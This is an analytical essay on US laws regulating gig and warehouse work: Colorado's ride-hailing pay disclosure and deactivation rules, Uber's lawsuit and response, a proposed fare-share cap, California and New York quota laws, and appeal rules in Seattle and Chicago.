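When a law makes every company disclose the same facts from the same day, outsiders can compare the software before and after that date. Colorado's ride-hailing law has such a date, 1 February 2025. American laws on warehouse quotas and on deactivation appeals offer weaker tests of disclosure's effect. All these laws also ban certain practices, so a change in the software could be a response to the disclosure or to the bans.

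### What Colorado drivers and riders now see

The Colorado union that used FairFare's pay data got its transparency bill passed in 2024. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024), covers companies such as Uber and Lyft, and a separate law covers delivery apps.

When the app offers a ride, it must show the driver her pay before tips, the distance and direction of the destination, and the estimated miles and minutes, including the drive to the pickup. After the ride, a single screen must show what the passenger paid, what the driver received and any tip, in larger type than anything else on the screen. The passenger must see the fare and the driver's pay before the app asks for a tip. Once a month, the driver also receives a report of her total pay, hours and miles, with the hours and miles divided into waiting, driving to pickups and carrying passengers.

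The monthly summary may be the most useful part. The Oxford researchers needed access requests from hundreds of British drivers to calculate hourly pay including waiting time. A Colorado driver can now use the summary to calculate her own by dividing her pay by her total hours.

The law requires companies to disclose results, not the parameters that the EU's Platform Work Directive covers, so a driver can learn that Uber kept $30 of a fare but not why. She sees the passenger's fare only after the ride, too late to turn the job down. Rostain, a Harvard law student who analysed the law for the blog OnLabor, gives the example of a $70 trip that takes 41 minutes and pays the driver $25. The passenger's screen shows only those two dollar amounts. If the driver spent nine minutes reaching the passenger, she earned $30 an hour before fuel, wear on the car and any wait beforehand.

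### What Uber changed

Uber sued three weeks before the disclosures were due to start, arguing that the state was violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Its lawyer said the message amounted to "You take too much money". The state replied that Uber was free to add context. On 31 January 2025, Judge Daniel Domenico refused to block the law, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber's challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). He did not rule on whether it was constitutional. He noted that Uber had taken part in the legislative process for over a year without raising this objection, and he was unsure whether tips would fall as Uber predicted.

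Uber then told Colorado drivers that riders could no longer tip during a trip, which it said would cost drivers millions of dollars a year. It also withdrew four driver rewards, according to *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks*, an article in the Denver newspaper Westword. Two of the rewards let drivers phone a person for help instead of using a chatbot. Another let them pick one of five Denver districts to work in for two hours a day, and the fourth gave them extra chances to request rides towards a destination such as home. Uber said it made these changes to comply with the law, but Elliott Awatt, a driver and union member, called them "strictly retaliation".

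On tipping, the text of the law supports the drivers. Riders must see what they "paid or will pay" before the app offers a tip, so an estimate during the ride would be enough. The law also requires a ride offer to include any tip the rider has already chosen, which would make no sense if riders could tip only afterwards. Uber's explanation was that the fare is not final until the trip ends. Two months earlier, the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics had addressed this problem in its official guidance, *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion ("INFO") #23B*. In one example, a passenger changes destination on the way, and the company may either wait for the final figures or show an estimate and correct it later.

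Uber had a better case on the rewards. The law forbids companies from limiting a driver's ride offers, support, or destination or area preferences because she declined rides. Uber had reserved its district option for drivers with high acceptance rates. It could not lawfully keep that condition, but it could have kept the option without it. Uber did not answer when Westword asked which parts of the law required it to remove the rewards.

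The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics revised its guidance on 14 November 2025. The new version explicitly allows riders to tip during or before a ride, and allows a few seconds for the fare screen to load. A company may offer better support to drivers who have completed 100 rides in three months, but not to those who accept 90% of offers. Three days before the revision, Uber had moved to drop its lawsuit after settling with the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). The timing suggests a connection, but the two sides did not disclose the settlement terms.

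Lyft's response is the best evidence that Uber had a choice. Westword found that Lyft had complied while adding almost no difficulty for riders, including when they tipped. Awatt said that Lyft had already been showing drivers exact addresses, so it may have had less to change. On a test ride with Uber, Westword's reporter could not tip on the way, and the fare screen still had not loaded five minutes after the ride. Uber had warned in its lawsuit that riders would wait about a dozen seconds. One ride soon after the launch cannot show how common such delays were, but a badly built screen could also cost drivers tips.

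### Tips and pay since the law

The law and Uber's response to it could have opposite effects on tips. A passenger who sees that the driver gets $25 of a $70 fare may tip more, but one who has already left the car may forget to tip. Awatt said his tips were the same or higher. Rostain notes that some other drivers reported an increase and that Uber cited no data showing a fall. The researchers behind FairFare planned to study the question with their trip records, but one of them said in *Revolutionizing Rideshare*, a blog post from the Princeton research centre CITP, that the effect "remains to be seen".

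Comparing Uber's tips with Lyft's would help separate the effect of disclosure from that of timing. Passengers of both companies now see what the driver earns, but Uber also stopped them from tipping during the ride. If tips rose at Lyft and fell at Uber, the change in when passengers can tip would be the more likely cause of the fall.

In FairFare's records, Uber's share of fares had already fallen sharply by 2024, before the law required companies to disclose anything, so anyone comparing 2022 with 2026 might wrongly credit the law.

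National figures show the opposite trend. NELP (2025), a workers' rights organisation, cites a Columbia Business School study in which Uber's share rose from about 32% at the start of upfront pricing to 42% by the end of 2024. NELP also points out that Uber stopped publishing its average worldwide take rate in the first quarter of 2025. Colorado drivers gained access to information about their own trips in the same quarter.

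Since August 2026, companies have also had to send data to the state twice a year. They must report each driver's pay, miles and time spent on rides and pickups, and supply fares and pay for a sample of one ride in a thousand. The public can request these records after the state has removed drivers' identities and given the company a chance to object. These records should give a much better picture of pay than volunteers' data. But the first report covers January to June 2026, so the state has no equivalent figures from before the law, though FairFare's older records could fill part of the gap.

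### Enforcement in Colorado

A company that breaks the law can owe $1,000 to each affected driver or passenger and a fine of $100 per violation to the state. An outage that hid the fare screen from 5,000 drivers could in theory cost $5 million in payments to drivers alone. Drivers can also sue and recover their legal fees if they win.

If a fault seems accidental, the division may first send a letter asking the company to show that it has complied. If the company has fixed the problem promptly and fully, the division closes the matter without a penalty. Legislative analysts likewise expected little revenue from fines because the state's wage law encourages officials to waive most of them once an employer complies (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). This is a sensible way to deal with software faults, but a successful intervention may leave no public order. A lack of published penalties would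 therefore be weak evidence that companies had obeyed the law.

### Account closures and human review

The 2024 law also changed how companies may remove drivers. Companies had to write a deactivation policy by 1 May 2025 and follow it from June. The policy must list each violation and its consequences, and a company may not deactivate anyone for a reason that is not on the list. The company has 24 hours to send the driver its reasons, though it can withhold them if the case involves an allegation of assault or similar misconduct. The driver then has 30 days to challenge the decision, and the company normally has 14 days to review it.

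A driver can get help from a state-certified driver organisation, which the companies fund at up to seven cents per ride. This is similar to the paid expert that workers' representatives get under the Platform Work Directive, but it helps individual drivers with a grievance rather than a union examining a planned system.

These rules control the procedure far more than the standard a driver has to meet. In an example from the state's guidance, a company deactivates anyone whose customer rating falls below 50%, and a driver at 48% objects that some of her customers' reviews were unfair. She knows why she lost her account and gets the decision reviewed, but the company may confirm it without considering whether the customers were unfair, because its policy depends only on the rating.

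A second law, in force since 12 August 2026, requires "meaningful human review" before a driver's deactivation becomes permanent, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Transportation Network Company Consumer Protection*. Companies must also begin a review within seven business days of certain serious complaints. The Colorado Sun describes the rule more broadly, saying that a person, not an algorithm, must review complaints against drivers.

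This law grew out of concern for passengers, so its requirement for human review did not result from anything drivers had discovered about the software. Its co-sponsor, state representative Jenny Willford, had reported being sexually assaulted during a Lyft ride in 2024. Governor Jared Polis vetoed an earlier version in 2025, when Uber threatened to leave the state. The companies did not oppose the 2026 bill, according to *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026), an article on the business news site TSS Colorado.

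The same law also makes mistaken deactivations more harmful to drivers. Companies will share information about the drivers they deactivate, and TSS Colorado reports that a ban by any company with at least 1,500 drivers will apply across all the state's ride-hailing apps. A wrongly accused driver could previously switch from Uber to Lyft, but now depends much more on the quality of the human review, which Colorado has yet to test.

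### The attempt to cap Uber's share

Colorado legislators also tried to regulate pay directly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Transportation Network Company Maximum Percent Fare Retention* (2026) would have let a company keep at most 20% of each fare, not counting tips, taxes, tolls and airport fees. The bill passed the House 38 to 26 on 11 May, and a Senate committee rejected it 6 to 3 the next day.

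The treasurer of a drivers' cooperative estimated that the cap would bring Colorado drivers another $22 million a year. Uber's Harry Hartfield told legislators that the company lost money on about a quarter of its rides in the state and that the cap would force it to double its prices. The cap applied to each trip separately, which would have made those losses harder to recover. Uber might now lose $2 on a short ride and recover it by keeping $14 of a $40 fare, but under the bill it could have kept only $8 of the $40.

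The claim about doubling prices is harder to accept. Assuming Uber needed to keep the same amount per ride, a 20% cap would double fares only if it currently kept 40% of them. FairFare estimated Uber's average share in Colorado at about 24% in 2024, though it excluded loss-making rides and may have treated costs differently. Hartfield's figure would be more plausible if it included insurance, which the bill did not exclude from the fare. Uber and Lyft said that insurance and other state requirements already cost them more than 20% of each ride.

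More than a year after the disclosures began, the two sides still disagreed on the basic numbers. TSS Colorado reported studies in which drivers kept an average of 40% of the fare, which would leave 60% for the company and its costs. Every driver could look up her own trips, but legislators had no official average because the first state reports were not due until August. The bill would also have made companies report taxes, airport fees and similar charges separately, which would have helped settle the argument even without a cap.

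Opponents relied on a Seattle study that they said showed drivers earned less after the city raised their minimum pay, because demand fell and more drivers competed for the remaining work. The result may not apply to a cap on the company's share, which is different from a minimum rate of pay. But the objection is reasonable, because changing how a fare is divided might reduce the number of rides, which simply showing drivers the division is unlikely to do.

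### Warehouse quotas in California and New York

Quota laws apply the same approach to workers like the pickers described earlier. California's took effect in January 2022 and New York's in June 2023. They cover employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. The employer must give each worker a written description of her quotas, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the possible penalty for falling short. She can also request 90 days of her own speed data. In New York, she can request combined figures for similar workers at the same site as well, to see whether her pace is unusual.

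Besides requiring disclosure, both laws bar employers from setting quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet, and from punishing anyone for missing a quota that was never disclosed. The second ban works like the Houston settlement because it stops employers from using secret standards against workers.

In 2024 California's labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands. Amazon appealed. It said it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers over a long period, partly by comparing them with their colleagues. García-Brower said this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

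The dispute shows that any law requiring employers to disclose a number is hard to apply when software ranks workers against each other. Suppose the software flags the slowest 5% of pickers each week. Nobody can tell a picker on Monday how many items she needs to pick, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. If people speed up to avoid a warning, the cut-off rises. The employer could still disclose the percentage, the group it compares and last week's cut-off, which would tell her most of what she needs to know. If courts accepted that a ranking is not a quota, employers could avoid the law by replacing their targets with rankings.

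In June 2021, three months before the California legislature passed the quota bill, Amazon changed how it calculated "time off task", the time when a worker's equipment records no activity. It began to average this time over a longer period, so that one long gap would count for less. Bad publicity or the prospect of the law may have influenced Amazon, but the duty to disclose quotas cannot have caused the change directly, because it did not yet apply.

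Large American warehouses report their injuries to the federal government every year, but these records cannot easily show whether disclosure laws made workers better off. A fall in injuries after 2022 could be due to any of several other changes. The pandemic surge in orders faded as California's law came in. In December 2024 Amazon agreed with the federal safety regulator to take steps against strain injuries at its warehouses nationwide, and in June 2025 New York began to require employers to assess and reduce the risk of such injuries.

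A US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's internal studies had linked fast work to injuries, which Amazon disputed. If the committee was right, its finding is a good argument for limiting the pace of work, but it does not show that telling a picker her target makes her safer. She might even work faster to be sure of meeting it.

### Appeals in Seattle and removals in Chicago

Seattle's ordinance on deactivation took effect in January 2025 and protects app-based workers such as couriers. The U.S. District Court's *Order Denying Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction* (2024) rejected Uber's request to block the ordinance and summarised its terms. Workers can challenge a deactivation, and the city can investigate. Companies must have a deactivation policy that meets the ordinance's standards and keep the records they relied on to justify each decision.

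Seattle's duty to keep records fills a gap in the Platform Work Directive, which does not require a record of what a human reviewer looked at. If Marta worked in Seattle and her platform accused her of fraud, it would have to keep the location data. An investigator could then check whether the evidence supported the accusation, and several cases with the same fault might reveal a problem in the software.

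Chicago has published figures on how many removed ride-hailing drivers get their accounts back, which are needed to judge whether appeals work. Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, reports that companies reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed. Drivers and their advocates told her that the appeal procedures favour the companies.

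If 1,100 drivers got their accounts back, that would be just under 4% of the 30,000 removed. This is far below the share of deactivated workers in the Texas survey who said they were later cleared, but it is not a success rate for appeals. Some of those removed may not have appealed because they had stopped driving or had no grounds to object. The success rate would be 55% if 2,000 drivers had appealed, but 5.5% if 20,000 had.

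Colorado's reports should avoid this problem. Companies there must state how many drivers they deactivated, how many asked for a review, and how many reviews led to reinstatement. Even then, a high reinstatement rate could mean either that reviewers take appeals seriously or that the software wrongly deactivates many drivers.

### Being seen and being forbidden

The table separates what companies must show from what they may not do.

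| Law | Must show | May not do | Evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Fares, pay, hours and deactivation policy | Penalise drivers for refusing rides, or deactivate them outside the policy | New disclosures and procedures, and an end to one reward tied to acceptance rates. Effect on pay unknown |
| Colorado, 2026 | Little that is new to drivers | Deactivate a driver permanently without human review | New procedure on paper |
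| California and New York quota laws | Quotas and speed data | Set quotas that prevent breaks, or punish workers for missing undisclosed ones | New disclosures, disputed by Amazon. Effect on pace and injuries unclear |
| Seattle, 2025 | Deactivation policy | Deactivate workers in breach of the ordinance's standards | New procedure on paper |

The clearest change to a decision rule was in Denver, where Uber stopped using acceptance rates to decide which drivers could choose a district. The ban better explains this change than the disclosures do, because drivers already knew that this option depended on their acceptance rate and learned nothing new about it from the new fare screen. In Europe, Uber also ended its automated deactivations under a rule that forbids them.

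Disclosure could still have an effect that is harder to detect, because average pay might not change. A company that knows passengers will see its share might avoid taking 60% of a fare, even though no law stops it. If so, trips where the company takes a very high share of the fare would be less common in Colorado than in neighbouring states, starting in February 2025.

Researchers could separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of other rules more easily if the two started at different times. Colorado's fare disclosures and its ban on penalising refusals both began on 1 February 2025, so either could explain a change in how drivers accept rides. If the ban had started six months later, researchers could have measured the effect of disclosure alone during those months. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have also passed warehouse quota laws, with different starting dates, but these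 laws combine disclosure with limits on quotas. Researchers can compare those states to learn whether the combined rules work, but not to isolate the effect of disclosure.

Enforcing a ban may also require disclosure. Rostain suggests that states could use large-scale reporting to check whether companies retaliate against drivers who decline rides. Colorado's current reports don't allow this check because they include each driver's pay and time spent on rides, but not the offers she received or refused. If Uber's software sent fewer good rides to drivers who often declined them, the state could see that some drivers earned less, but not whether those drivers had refused more rides.
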